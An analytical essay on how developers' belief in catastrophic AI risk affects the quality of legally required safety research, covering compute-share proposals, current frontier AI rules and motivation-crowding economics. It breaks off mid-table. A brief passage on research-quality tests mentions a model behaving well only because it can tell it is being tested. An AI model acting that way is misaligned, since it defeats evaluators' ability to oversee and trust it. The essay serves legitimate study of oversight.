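# How Leaders' and Researchers' Belief in the Risk Affects the Quality of Required AI Safety Research

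## The question and what it turns on

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers what a model can do, whether it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend (misalignment), and how people could keep control of it. Much of this work happens at the companies that build the most capable models, because they have the models and the computing power.

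Several proposals would require AI companies to do a minimum amount of safety research. Such a law can make a company spend the money, but it cannot make the company's leaders or researchers care about the results. This problem is greatest with a sceptical developer, meaning a company whose leaders think that catastrophic risk from AI (mass death, or a permanent loss of human control) is negligible, distant or already handled by ordinary incentives. If a regulator orders such a company to study that risk, how good will the research be?

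### Proposals for a minimum share

The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a short consensus paper by machine learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors. The paper, which *Science* published in May 2024, calls on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. It estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. The work that would count includes overseeing models more capable than their overseers, testing for dangerous capabilities, studying models' inner workings and reducing bias. A developer who doubts the risk of losing control of an AI system could therefore fill a good part of its third with bias work, which is useful but has little to do with that risk.

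*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a more detailed scheme based on computing power ("compute") instead of money. Frontier companies would have to use at least 25 percent of their compute for safety research, or donate it to outside nonprofits, and perhaps 70 percent for serving customers, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that the loss would be tolerable even if a company in effect spent all of it on capabilities.

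In October 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker took up the idea. His Frontier AI Safety Act would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW did not give the percentage, and its report was inconsistent on whether Becker had already introduced the bill or was about to.

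Any of these floors, once fully phased in, would be a large change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that this figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then was voluntary. Under the AI Futures Project's higher floor, safety would take five sixths of all compute not used to serve customers. Much of the new safety work would presumably fall to managers and researchers who had not chosen it.

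Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much extra safety compute might reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. In the baseline, a lab running at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety, and the model assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Shifting compute from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months, lowers that chance to 51 percent. With a starting chance of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan presents these figures as results of one conditional scenario with assumed hazards, so their absolute levels deserve little weight. The more important assumption is that safety compute produces safety knowledge at a rate that depends on the technology, while the lab has no objective of its own. Gan varies that rate from one-twentieth of the baseline to double the baseline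 to reflect how hard the science might turn out to be. A lab that did the work grudgingly would presumably also have a lower rate, but the model does not estimate how much lower.

### What the rules require now

None of the main American and European rules on frontier AI does this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and codes up to June 2026. The duties common to all nine are to write a safety framework, publish it (often in redacted form), assess risks and reduce them.

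California's SB 53 shows how such a rule works. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that its stricter duties apply to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, engages third parties and protects its models from theft. It must then follow the framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework itself, and a company sceptical of the risk has an incentive to make it undemanding. The advocacy group ARI complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law, and no proposal then on offer, required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

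The other rules differ in their details, most of all on whether an outsider must check the developer's work.

| Rule | Standing in late 2026 | Main duties | Outside evaluation | Minimum research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; whistleblower protection | Optional; the developer discloses whether it used any | None |
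| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published framework, more detailed than in California; incident reports within 72 hours; no whistleblower protection | Optional, with disclosure | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Published framework, risk assessment and mitigation | Mandatory | None |
| EU code of practice | Enforcement from August 2026 | Model evaluation, security, incident reports within 2 to 15 days, rules on risk culture | Expected, except for models similar to or safer than earlier ones | None |
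| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, a board committee | Independent auditor or evaluator | None |

The EU code comes closest to addressing belief. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires signatories to give their risk management teams appropriate resources, allow staff to challenge risk decisions openly, and keep risk staff independent, with incentives to estimate risk correctly. Part of this falls under the code's heading on promoting a healthy risk culture. These measures govern the conditions under which people who believe in a risk can speak up, but they don't specify how much research signatories must do.

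Six AI and chip companies signed the White House accord. The accord leaves them free to choose their own methods because it establishes no common auditor and no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Gan adds that it sets aside no compute for safety research.

Most of the bills under discussion follow the same pattern. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require published information, plans for severe risks, incident reports and review by independent verifiers. Anthropic's own draft bill includes testing, safety plans, incident reports and registered outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Senators have also debated a duty to take reasonable precautions, with government auditors testing the products, according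 to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The think tank IFP would have the government offer incentives to move resources into safety research or into wider use of AI once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. Only Becker's bill would set by law a share of research for safety, so required safety research in the strict sense remains a proposal. There is no record yet of how it works in AI, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

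### Why research is unlike a guard rail

Most legal safety requirements in other fields are easier to specify than AI safety research. A rule on guard rails can give the height of the rail and the load it must bear, and an inspector can check both. If an employer thinks the rule is silly but installs the rail properly, his opinion makes little difference to whether it stops a fall.

A research requirement can't specify the result in advance, because the research is supposed to find it. A regulator can count money, staff hours, compute and papers, but it is much harder to judge whether the team picked the right question or gave up too early. Economists model this distinction as measured and unmeasured effort.

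Even deciding what counts as safety research is difficult. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that companies will know far more about it than the regulator. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the results and, with approved exceptions, the code from their safety compute, because publication is simpler to check. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group concedes that if companies have to publish too much, they may keep their real production code out of the experiments, and the findings will apply less well to the systems that matter.

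The publication rule seems a sensible remedy for disguise. It does much less to address indifference, since a company can publish a dull study of an easy question without risk.

The overseer's task is even harder when tests find no problems. Bengio and colleagues point out that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one. Researchers could therefore report no problems after either a thorough search or a perfunctory one, and an outsider who reads only the report may be unable to tell which they did.

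Still, safety research differs from the guard rail only in degree. The EU code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before its release, and it lists the kinds of access they may need, including versions of the model with few safeguards. An inspector can check such things. Standard tests for known dangers are therefore fairly similar to the guard rail, while open questions, such as how to determine a model's actual goals, are very different from it.

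### Four tests of research quality

If papers and hours are poor measures, we need another one. Gan would measure safety knowledge by how much it reduces the hazard. That is right in principle, but we can't measure the reduction for a catastrophe that has not happened. A workable substitute is to ask four questions about a piece of research. The example here is a company that must find out whether its model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues raise.

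1. **The question bears on the danger.** Studying this problem passes. Studying whether the model is polite to customers, and entering it under safety, does not.
2. **The method could find bad news.** The researchers need situations that the model cannot easily distinguish from real use. A test that the model plainly recognises as a test would come out well whether or not there was a problem.
3. **The team reports the result honestly.** That includes the unfavourable runs, and how far the team looked before it stopped.
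4. **Someone acts on it.** The company delays the release, retrains the model or restricts its use. If the results are public, another developer or a regulator may act instead.

A project must pass all four tests to reduce the risk, so small losses at each test compound. As an illustration, if the tests are independent and 90 percent of projects pass each one at one company and 70 percent at another, the first company ends up with about 66 useful projects in a hundred and the second with 24. Someone who looked at any single test would see only a moderate difference between the companies.

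### Whose belief, and belief as opposed to what

Buy-in here means believing that a hazard is real and that work on it is worthwhile, and using one's time, money and authority accordingly. A chief executive who signs statements about extinction but never delays a product has little buy-in.

Belief in the risk can differ between levels of the same company. Top leaders decide on budgets and release dates, so their belief mostly affects whether anyone acts on a finding. Middle managers assign people to projects, set deadlines and often have a say in what the company publishes. They can weaken a programme that the leadership sincerely supports by staffing it with whoever is free. Researchers choose the questions and methods, within limits, and decide how long to keep looking after the first reassuring result. If a sceptical developer employs researchers who are convinced of the danger, they may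 do good research that the company could then fail to act on.

Three other things are easy to confuse with buy-in:

- Competence is the skill to do the work. A convinced team may lack it, and a brilliant engineer who finds the whole topic overblown may have plenty.
- Independence is freedom from pressure over the result. An outside auditor can have it without any particular view on AI risk.
- Budget covers money, staff and compute. It is the only one of these that a minimum share supplies directly.

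The distinction matters for policy because each problem has a different remedy. If required safety research is poor because the company has no experienced safety researchers, time and hiring will fix it. If it is poor because managers bury the findings, independent auditors may help. Only a lack of belief in the risk raises the problem that a spending law can't require people to believe.

### A strong claim and a weak one

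People who doubt that required research would work may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that research without buy-in is worthless, so the company spends money without reducing the risk. The weak claim is that a sceptical developer's research has some value, but less than a convinced developer's.

If the strong claim holds, a minimum share is pointless for the companies that most need compelling, and a legislator would do better to send the money to outside researchers, as the AI Futures Project's scheme permits. The implications of the weak claim depend on how much of the research's value is lost. Losing a tenth would hardly matter, but losing nine tenths would make the strong claim nearly true. Research can also do harm, a worse outcome than either claim describes, if a careless all-clear persuades a company or a regulator to go ahead with a dangerous model.

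Both claims concern the research, but requiring a minimum share of compute for safety may also have an effect that does not depend on the research's quality. A company cannot use that compute for capabilities, and the AI Futures Project notes that a high enough minimum would slow AI development by itself. In Gan's model, this depends on where the compute comes from. If it is taken from capability research, progress slows even when the safety work is poor. If it is taken from serving customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so worthless safety research would bring no benefit.

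In principle, evidence can separate the two claims fairly cleanly. The strong claim predicts no benefit when an organisation does safety work only because it is forced to. A few well-documented cases in which unwilling organisations complied and harm fell would refute it. Testing the weak claim requires comparing what happened after the same requirement was imposed on organisations with more and with less buy-in. If the results did not differ, belief would not matter much and the weak claim would fail too.

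Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Firms whose managers care about safety also tend to be well run and well funded, so a raw correlation may reflect competence or money rather than belief. A good safety record can itself lead staff to say that their managers are committed. The requirement may also raise or lower buy-in after some years. Trials in which chance or an outside rule decides who must do the work avoid some of these problems. But they mostly concern inspections, equipment and procedures, where the overseer could say in advance what a good result looked like, so a finding that compulsion works there applies only partly to research on an open question.

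## Theory: why imposed work may lose quality

Two theories predict that people do worse work under compulsion. In the first, called motivation crowding, outside pressure weakens their own desire to do the work. In the second, they shift their effort toward whatever the overseer can count, even if they care about the work as much as before. The theories differ on which companies are at risk of producing poor research.

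### Frey's model of crowding

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) sets out the economist Bruno Frey's model of the first effect. A principal, such as an employer or a regulator, wants an agent to perform a task. The agent chooses a level of performance, P, and the principal chooses the strength, E, of an outside intervention, which may consist of rewards, orders or penalties.

The agent receives benefits B and bears costs C, both of which depend on P and E. Each extra unit of performance brings less benefit than the last and costs more. The agent therefore raises P until one more unit would bring exactly as much benefit as it costs:

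B_P = C_P

The subscript P means the change in B or C when P rises slightly. A second subscript shows how that marginal benefit or cost itself changes. B_PE, for example, is the effect of the intervention on the benefit of an extra unit of performance. When E rises, the agent moves to a new P at which the two sides are equal again, so both sides must have changed by the same amount:

B_PE + B_PP · dP/dE = C_PE + C_PP · dP/dE

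Solving for the change in performance gives:

dP/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is always positive, because marginal cost rises with P and marginal benefit falls, so the numerator determines whether performance goes up or down. The term −C_PE is the ordinary incentive effect. A penalty for shirking lowers the relative marginal cost of performing, so C_PE is negative and subtracting it raises P. B_PE is the crowding effect, which is negative if the intervention makes the agent value the work less (crowding out) and positive if it makes the agent value it more (crowding in).

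Standard economic models set B_PE to zero, so more pressure always produces more performance. In Frey's model, the result depends on whether pressure lowers the marginal benefit of performing by more than it lowers the marginal cost. Suppose a new rule lowers the marginal cost by 2 and the marginal benefit by 3. The numerator is −3 + 2 = −1, so performance falls. If the marginal benefit falls by only 1, the numerator is −1 + 2 = 1, and performance rises.

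The crowding-out model applies only when people have some intrinsic motivation, meaning they are willing to do the task for its own sake or because it seems to matter. Frey and Jegen point out that once pressure has completely crowded out this motivation, more pressure brings more work, as it ordinarily does. They also fault an earlier review of experiments, which had found little crowding out, for including dull tasks that participants never wanted to do. A developer who is sceptical of the risk starts with little intrinsic motivation for pressure to crowd out.

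The second premise is that the agent experiences the intervention as controlling. According to Frey and Jegen, people lose motivation when an intervention takes away their sense of deciding for themselves, or implies that nobody appreciates their commitment and competence. They gain motivation when the intervention seems supportive.

Some field evidence fits this. Frey and Jegen describe a study by Barkema of 116 managers at Dutch firms in 1985, which measured how regularly, how formally and by what criteria others evaluated them. Managers worked longer hours when a parent company controlled them more closely, and shorter hours when their own chief executive did. Control by a board of directors had no clear effect. A law that covers a whole industry is presumably more like the distant parent company, while a manager who checks a research team's compliance every week is more like the chief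 executive. But Barkema measured effort in hours, which are easy to count. Closer control by chief executives could also correlate with shorter hours because they watched their least diligent managers most closely.

Frey and Jegen also cite a comparison of Swiss cantons in three years between 1965 and 1978. In the cantons where citizens had the most direct say over laws, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average. This may mean that people comply more willingly with rules they helped to make. The finding is difficult to apply to AI companies, because a sceptical developer that helped to write a research requirement could weaken it.

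The later survey *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out* acknowledges that how much crowding out matters in practice is still disputed. Frey and Jegen would not be surprised to find little of it in competitive firms, because successful firms may learn to apply outside pressure in a supportive way. The model may therefore apply less well to AI developers, which compete hard with each other.

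### How an outside demand can become one's own

The idea that control undermines motivation comes from the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. *Self-determination theory and work motivation* (Gagné and Deci, 2005) traces how their theory developed. According to the early version, rewards, deadlines, surveillance and evaluation tend to reduce people's sense of autonomy and therefore their interest in a task, while choice and positive feedback tend to increase interest.

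This version was hard to apply to work. Many jobs are not interesting, and most people need the money. It also seemed to make managers choose between encouraging interest and offering rewards. Deci and Ryan therefore developed self-determination theory, which distinguishes kinds of outside motivation by how far people have taken a demand on as their own. They call this process internalisation. Applied to a researcher who must test a model for dangerous behaviour, the kinds are:

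- External regulation: she runs the test because her manager will check.
- Introjected regulation: she runs it because she would feel guilty or inadequate if she didn't.
- Identified regulation: she runs it because she thinks the answer is important.
- Integrated regulation: she also sees work of this kind as part of who she is.

Gagné and Deci give the example of nurses who bathe patients willingly because they value the patients' comfort, although the task is not interesting. People need not pass through the four kinds in order. Someone who joined a safety team only because her employer assigned her could therefore come to believe in the work.

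Buy-in is closest to identified and integrated regulation. Deci and Ryan reserve the term "intrinsic motivation" for enjoyment of the activity itself, which need not involve any belief in the risk. A researcher might be fascinated by how a model works and think talk of catastrophe is silly. Her curiosity would probably keep her looking after the first reassuring result, but it would give her no particular reason to choose the questions most relevant to the danger.

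*Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research on these kinds of motivation. Enjoyment best explains most outcomes at work, but identified regulation explains performance better. External regulation has a negligible effect on performance. Introjected regulation is associated with better performance but worse well-being.

These results support the view that belief in the work matters, but they come from many occupations, and people who perform well may come to value their work as a result. The finding on external regulation also doesn't mean that rules achieve nothing. The questionnaires measure people's reasons for working, so the results compare people with different reasons, not companies with and without a legal duty. Evidence from education is perhaps closer to research. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*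 (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) reviews experiments and field studies that link fully internalised motivation to high-quality learning.

According to Gagné and Deci, whether people internalise a demand depends on three needs. People who feel competent at the task and connected to those around them tend to adopt the values of their surroundings. But they also need some autonomy to reach identified or integrated regulation, and without it they may comply only out of guilt.

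A rule that fixes the amount of required safety research but lets researchers choose the questions should therefore motivate them more than one that prescribes every study. But a sceptical manager given the same freedom could choose harmless questions, so it matters who in the company gets to choose. And if people adopt the values around them, new safety researchers at a sceptical company may become sceptical too.

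### What people infer from a requirement

Frey's model includes a crowding term but does not derive it from anything more basic. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, derive it from what the agent infers about the principal. In their main example, the principal knows how unpleasant a task is, while the agent has only a rough impression. The principal offers a bonus for success. The agent then wonders why she thought a bonus necessary, and works only if

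chance of success × (own payoff + bonus) ≥ expected cost of the effort

Suppose success is certain and worth 10 to the agent, who puts the burden of the effort at 8. He would work without a bonus. When the principal offers a bonus of 3, he concludes that the task must be worse than he thought and raises his estimate of the burden to 12. He still works, because success and the bonus are together worth 13. If she later withdraws the bonus, he stops, because success alone is worth only 10. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, too, rewards increase effort in the short run and reduce the agent's willingness to do the task later.

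The result holds only if the principal knows something relevant that the agent does not, and is more inclined to offer rewards when the task is unattractive or the agent is weak. If she is more inclined to offer them when the prospects are good, rewards increase motivation instead. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a manager who moves from a fixed salary to leading a new division with performance pay. The manager can reasonably take the new contract as a sign of trust.

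Neither condition fits a regulator and an AI company well. The company usually knows more about its models than the regulator does, so it learns little about them from a new rule. A regulator that receives incident reports from the whole industry might know more about the overall danger. But that regulator would presumably require more research when the danger looked greater, so a sensible company would treat the requirement as evidence that the work was important. A determined sceptic could instead attribute the rule to politics and learn nothing from it. Law might also work through social norms. Tirole (2009) argues in *Motivation intrinsèque, incitations et normes sociales* that law can change them.

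The conditions are more likely to hold inside the company. A chief executive knows whether she would delay a product because of a safety finding, but her researchers often don't. If she presents the safety programme as something the law requires, the researchers may conclude that nobody will act on the results. Even those who believe in the risk would then have less reason to work hard on it.

Bénabou and Tirole also consider uneven monitoring. If an agent sometimes knows that the principal cannot catch him, the threat of punishment improves his behaviour when she is watching but can worsen it when she is not. In their example, a strict ban on smoking makes a teenager more tempted to smoke where his parents can't see him. The equivalent in research would be a team that keeps careful records of its hours but puts less thought into its questions.

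Principals offer the strongest incentives to the agents who are least willing to work, so an observer who compares incentives with results may conclude that incentives do harm even when they help. Regulators likewise tend to impose the strictest rules on the worst companies, so a raw comparison would make the rules look useless or harmful.

### Measured and unmeasured effort

The second theory does not require motivation to change. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would probably put more effort into the basic skills that the tests cover, and less into encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression.

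When tasks compete for a worker's attention, it can be best not to reward results at all, even if some results can be measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom show this with the example of a building contractor. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure care and helpful advice, without which the job is worth nothing. In the model, any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor put all his attention into finishing on time. On a fixed fee, he does a moderate amount of work and divides his attention as the homeowner prefers.

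The fixed fee works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor likes working, up to a point, and doesn't mind which part of the job he does. They note that such unpaid willingness is usually irrelevant in models with a single task but can matter a great deal in models with several. A safety researcher who believes in the risk resembles this contractor, but a sceptical developer doesn't, because it has profitable uses for the same people and compute and strongly prefers them to safety research.

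Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides changing the reward. One is to restrict competing activities, most severely where the main task is hard to measure. Employers do this when they ban private business during working hours. A cap on capability research, such as the one implied by the AI Futures Project's proposed split of compute, would similarly remove an attractive alternative to safety work, but it would not make a sceptic choose better safety questions.

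The other remedy is to separate the tasks, so that one person does the easily measured work under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. For example, a developer could face fines over standard safety tests while an outside institute studies open questions on a fixed grant. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks cannot be separated, since a worker who must produce quickly may always be able to sacrifice quality for speed.

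The theory depends heavily on whether the tasks compete for effort. Most of the paper assumes that they do, and Holmstrom and Milgrom list this among its simplifications. In their more general version, work on one task can make another easier, in which case rewarding the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one.

### A worked example

A small model shows how much this assumption matters. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates. A developer chooses measured effort m and unmeasured effort u, neither of which can be negative, to maximise

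w·m + θ·u − (m² + u² + 2k·m·u)/2

Here w is the reward for measured output, which can include avoiding a fine, and θ (theta) is buy-in, the value the developer itself places on unmeasured effort. The last part is the cost of effort. Each kind of effort raises the cost of the other if k is positive and lowers it if k is negative.

When both kinds of effort are above zero, the developer's best choice is

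m = (w − kθ)/(1 − k²) and u = (θ − kw)/(1 − k²)

If a formula gives a negative number, the developer sets that kind of effort to zero and chooses only how much of the other to do. The table shows the effect of raising w from 0 to 1 for a committed developer (θ = 1) and a sceptic (θ = 0.2). The rows with crowding assume the reward also lowers the committed developer's buy-in to 0.7.

| Developer | k | Measured effort, w = 0 → 1 | Unmeasured effort, w = 0 → 1 |
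|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.5 | 0 → 0.67 | 1 → 0.67 |
| Committed, with crowding | 0.5 | 0 → 0.87 | 1 → 0.27 |
| Sceptic | 0.5 | 0 → 1 | 0.2 → 0 |
| Committed | −0.5 | 0.67 → 2 | 1.33 → 2 |
| Committed, with crowding | −0.5 | 0.67 → 1.8 | 1.33 → 1.6 |
| Sceptic | −0.5 | 0.13 → 1.47 | 0.27 → 0.93 |

When measured and unmeasured effort compete, the sceptic does plenty of measured work and no unmeasured work, as critics of required research fear. A small increase in buy-in would not help, because unmeasured effort stays at zero until buy-in exceeds k·w, which is 0.5 in this case. The sceptic's buy-in would have to rise to more than two and a half times its current level.

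When measured work helps unmeasured work, the sceptic's unmeasured effort more than triples. Most of the increase does not depend on belief, since a developer with no buy-in would still put in unmeasured effort of 0.67.

A minimum share sets a floor on measured effort instead of paying for it, but the pattern is the same. If a law forces the sceptic to set m at 1, unmeasured effort falls to 0 when k = 0.5 and rises to 0.7 when k = −0.5.

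In AI safety research, k could plausibly be positive or negative. Required reports and routine tests may take up the time of the few senior researchers who could have worked on harder questions, which would make k positive. But a company that has to run tests must also hire people who understand them, build the software and give the team access to its models. Following up a strange result then takes much less work, so k could be negative. k may also be positive in the first year, when required work and other research compete for scarce staff, and negative later, when they share tools and experience. None of the theories can be used to determine which effect is larger.

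### Who has motivation to lose

Crowding out mainly threatens developers who already care. In the example with k = 0.5, the committed developer loses 0.33 of its unmeasured effort because its attention shifts, and another 0.4 because its buy-in falls. The sceptic can lose only 0.2 in total. Frey's policy advice is consistent with this. In *Policy consequences of pay-for-performance and crowding-out* (2017), he warns against performance pay in the public sector and in charities that rely on volunteers, where many people presumably already believe in the work.

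A mandate would therefore destroy little motivation among a sceptical company's leaders, who have little interest in studying catastrophic risk to begin with. But the company may also employ researchers who believe in the risk and are motivated to study it. If it absorbs their projects into a compliance programme with weekly targets, it could crowd out that motivation and damage its best safety work.

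For the leaders of a sceptical company, the problem is unmeasured effort, and how much it matters depends on the type of research. Suppose first that measured and unmeasured effort each have some value alone, as they might in standard tests for known dangers. With k = 0.5, the requirement raises the sceptic's measured effort by 1 unit and lowers unmeasured effort by 0.2 units. This is a net gain if a unit of measured effort is worth more than a fifth of a unit of unmeasured effort. For the committed developer with crowding, it would have to be worth more than about 0.85 of a unit, so on these numbers a mandate is easier to justify for the sceptic.

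The calculation changes if the work is worthless without unmeasured effort, as the building job is without care. Research on a model's actual goals is probably like this, since a study of the wrong question is of little use. The sceptic's 1 unit of measured effort would then produce nothing when k = 0.5. It would produce something only if k were negative or the regulator found a way to measure more of the work.

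The example may still be too favourable to the sceptic, because it assumes that the developer places at least a small positive value on unmeasured effort. A thorough search for dangerous behaviour can delay a product. If a developer expects to lose more from finding such behaviour than it would gain by knowing about it, θ is negative. With k = −0.5 and w = 1, unmeasured effort reaches zero once θ falls to −0.5. Leaders who believe in the risk face the same commercial cost, but they also have a reason to want to find the behaviour.

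## Experiments on motivation and studies of researchers

The theories do not specify how much motivation people lose under outside pressure, or how much measured work displaces unmeasured work. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on this loss of motivation since the early 1970s, mostly with students and small sums of money. There are fewer studies of working scientists, but their situation is closer to that of a researcher whose employer assigns her to AI safety.

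### Deci's puzzles

Edward Deci published the founding experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the first, 24 participants assembled three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions on different days. Deci paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session, then told them in the third that the money had run out. The other group was never told about payment. Midway through the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room on a pretext, and an observer secretly timed how long each participant kept working on the puzzles with magazines and other distractions available. Deci used this free-choice time to measure intrinsic motivation. It fell in both groups, but much more in the paid group.

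The difference was only marginally significant, as Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico concede in *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019). Their account is sympathetic, since Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory with Deci, but they say that a paper with such small samples would very likely not be published today. Calder had already listed a number of problems with Deci's methods in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (1975).

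The second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines. Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. Over the following weeks, the team that was never paid kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its payment hardly improved and tended to miss more shifts. The students were doing real work, but with only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could explain the result.

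In the third experiment, Deci replaced money with praise, and the participants he praised kept up their interest while the others lost some of theirs. He also found in 1972 that paying people just for turning up did not reduce their interest. A salaried researcher is in roughly that position because her pay doesn't depend on each test she runs, though a weekly quota of completed tests would be more like paying her a dollar per puzzle.

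Other psychologists later found the same effect with different tasks. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello with 20-month-olds, who readily pick up things that adults drop. Toddlers who received a toy for helping later helped less often than those who received thanks or no response. Helping resembles buy-in more than solving puzzles does, because the child presumably helps for the sake of the result.

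All these experiments measure what people do after the reward has stopped. A legal research requirement would normally stay in force, so the closest equivalent to free-choice time is work that nobody checks, such as following up an odd result after completing the required test.

### The dispute between the meta-analyses

In *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1994) pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not in general reduce intrinsic motivation, and that praise increases it. They found a loss, which they considered minimal, only when people expected a tangible reward just for doing a task. In a follow-up, Eisenberger and Cameron called the harmful effect of rewards largely a myth.

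Deci's side answered with a larger analysis of 128 studies, Deci, Koestner and Ryan's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999). It gives the difference between rewarded and unrewarded people as d, which counts standard deviations. Free-choice time changed as follows:

| What people had to do for the reward | Effect on free-choice time (d) |
|---|---|
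| Work on the task at all | −0.40 |
| Complete the task | −0.36 |
| Perform well | −0.28 |
| Nothing; they received positive feedback | +0.33 |

At d = −0.40, roughly 66 percent of unrewarded people would spend more free time on the task than the average rewarded person. The effect is moderate, and the two groups overlap a great deal. A minimum share of compute most resembles the first row, since a developer meets it by doing the work, regardless of the results. But it comes with a penalty instead of a prize, and it applies to a company instead of a person.

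Most of the dispute was about how to handle the data. According to Frey and Jegen, Cameron and Pierce had left out nearly 20 percent of the relevant studies as outliers, included dull tasks, compared some groups with the wrong controls and misclassified other studies. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, repeated that the earlier review was seriously flawed. Ryan and colleagues report that nobody then significantly challenged the 1999 figures, but the journal did print a comment on them with a title that mentions the "uses and abuses" of meta-analysis.

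The two sides agreed more than their language suggests. Both found that praise helps and that a tangible reward for merely doing a task can hurt, so they disagreed mainly about how large the harm is and how many situations it occurs in. The 1999 review has the better case on interesting tasks, because leaving out a fifth of the studies and adding boring tasks would both tend to hide an effect. But the boring tasks may be more relevant to a sceptical developer, because an engineer who considers AI catastrophe a fantasy may find a test for it just as tedious.

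### Fines and small payments

Fines are closer to regulation than rewards are. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. They withdrew it without explanation at the start of week 17.

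Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. The average was 16 during the twelve weeks of the fine and 19 in the four weeks after its removal. The increase was gradual, over three or four weeks, and occurred in all six centres. In the four centres without a fine, the average went from 10 to 9 to 8 over the same periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini explain this more by what parents learned from the fine than by a loss of guilt. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents had stayed within limits partly for fear of some unknown and more serious consequence, such as losing their child's place. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that paying 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. This explains why parents tested the limits gradually, and why they didn't return to their old habits when the fine was removed. Many readers instead think that parents used to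 feel bad about imposing on the teacher, and now felt that they were buying a service. The price was reasonable, since parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and half an hour of babysitting cost 7.50 to 10 shekels.

Their explanation applies well to AI law. A developer that neglects safety research today cannot know how courts, customers or legislators would react after an accident. Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine per violation is no more than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's yearly revenue. If a research requirement carried a similar penalty and a developer believed nothing worse would follow, it might reasonably treat the fine as a fee for skipping the work.

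The day-care result may not generalize. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the day-care study into a survey experiment with participants from Amazon's online labour market. Fines reduced the lateness participants anticipated and did not change their moral view of it. People may be poor at predicting how they would behave after a month of paying fines, so this is weaker evidence than the conduct of real parents. But a French city that began fining late parents also had fewer delays after a year. The city had involved parents in drawing up the rule, explained the burden on staff, and tied the fine to the length of the delay and to parents' income. It also kept the option of excluding the child, so parents had no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen.

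The size of a payment also matters. In *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), students at the University of Haifa answered 50 questions from an IQ test. All received 60 shekels for taking part, and three of the four groups received extra money for each correct answer.

| Extra pay per correct answer | Average correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 |
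| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

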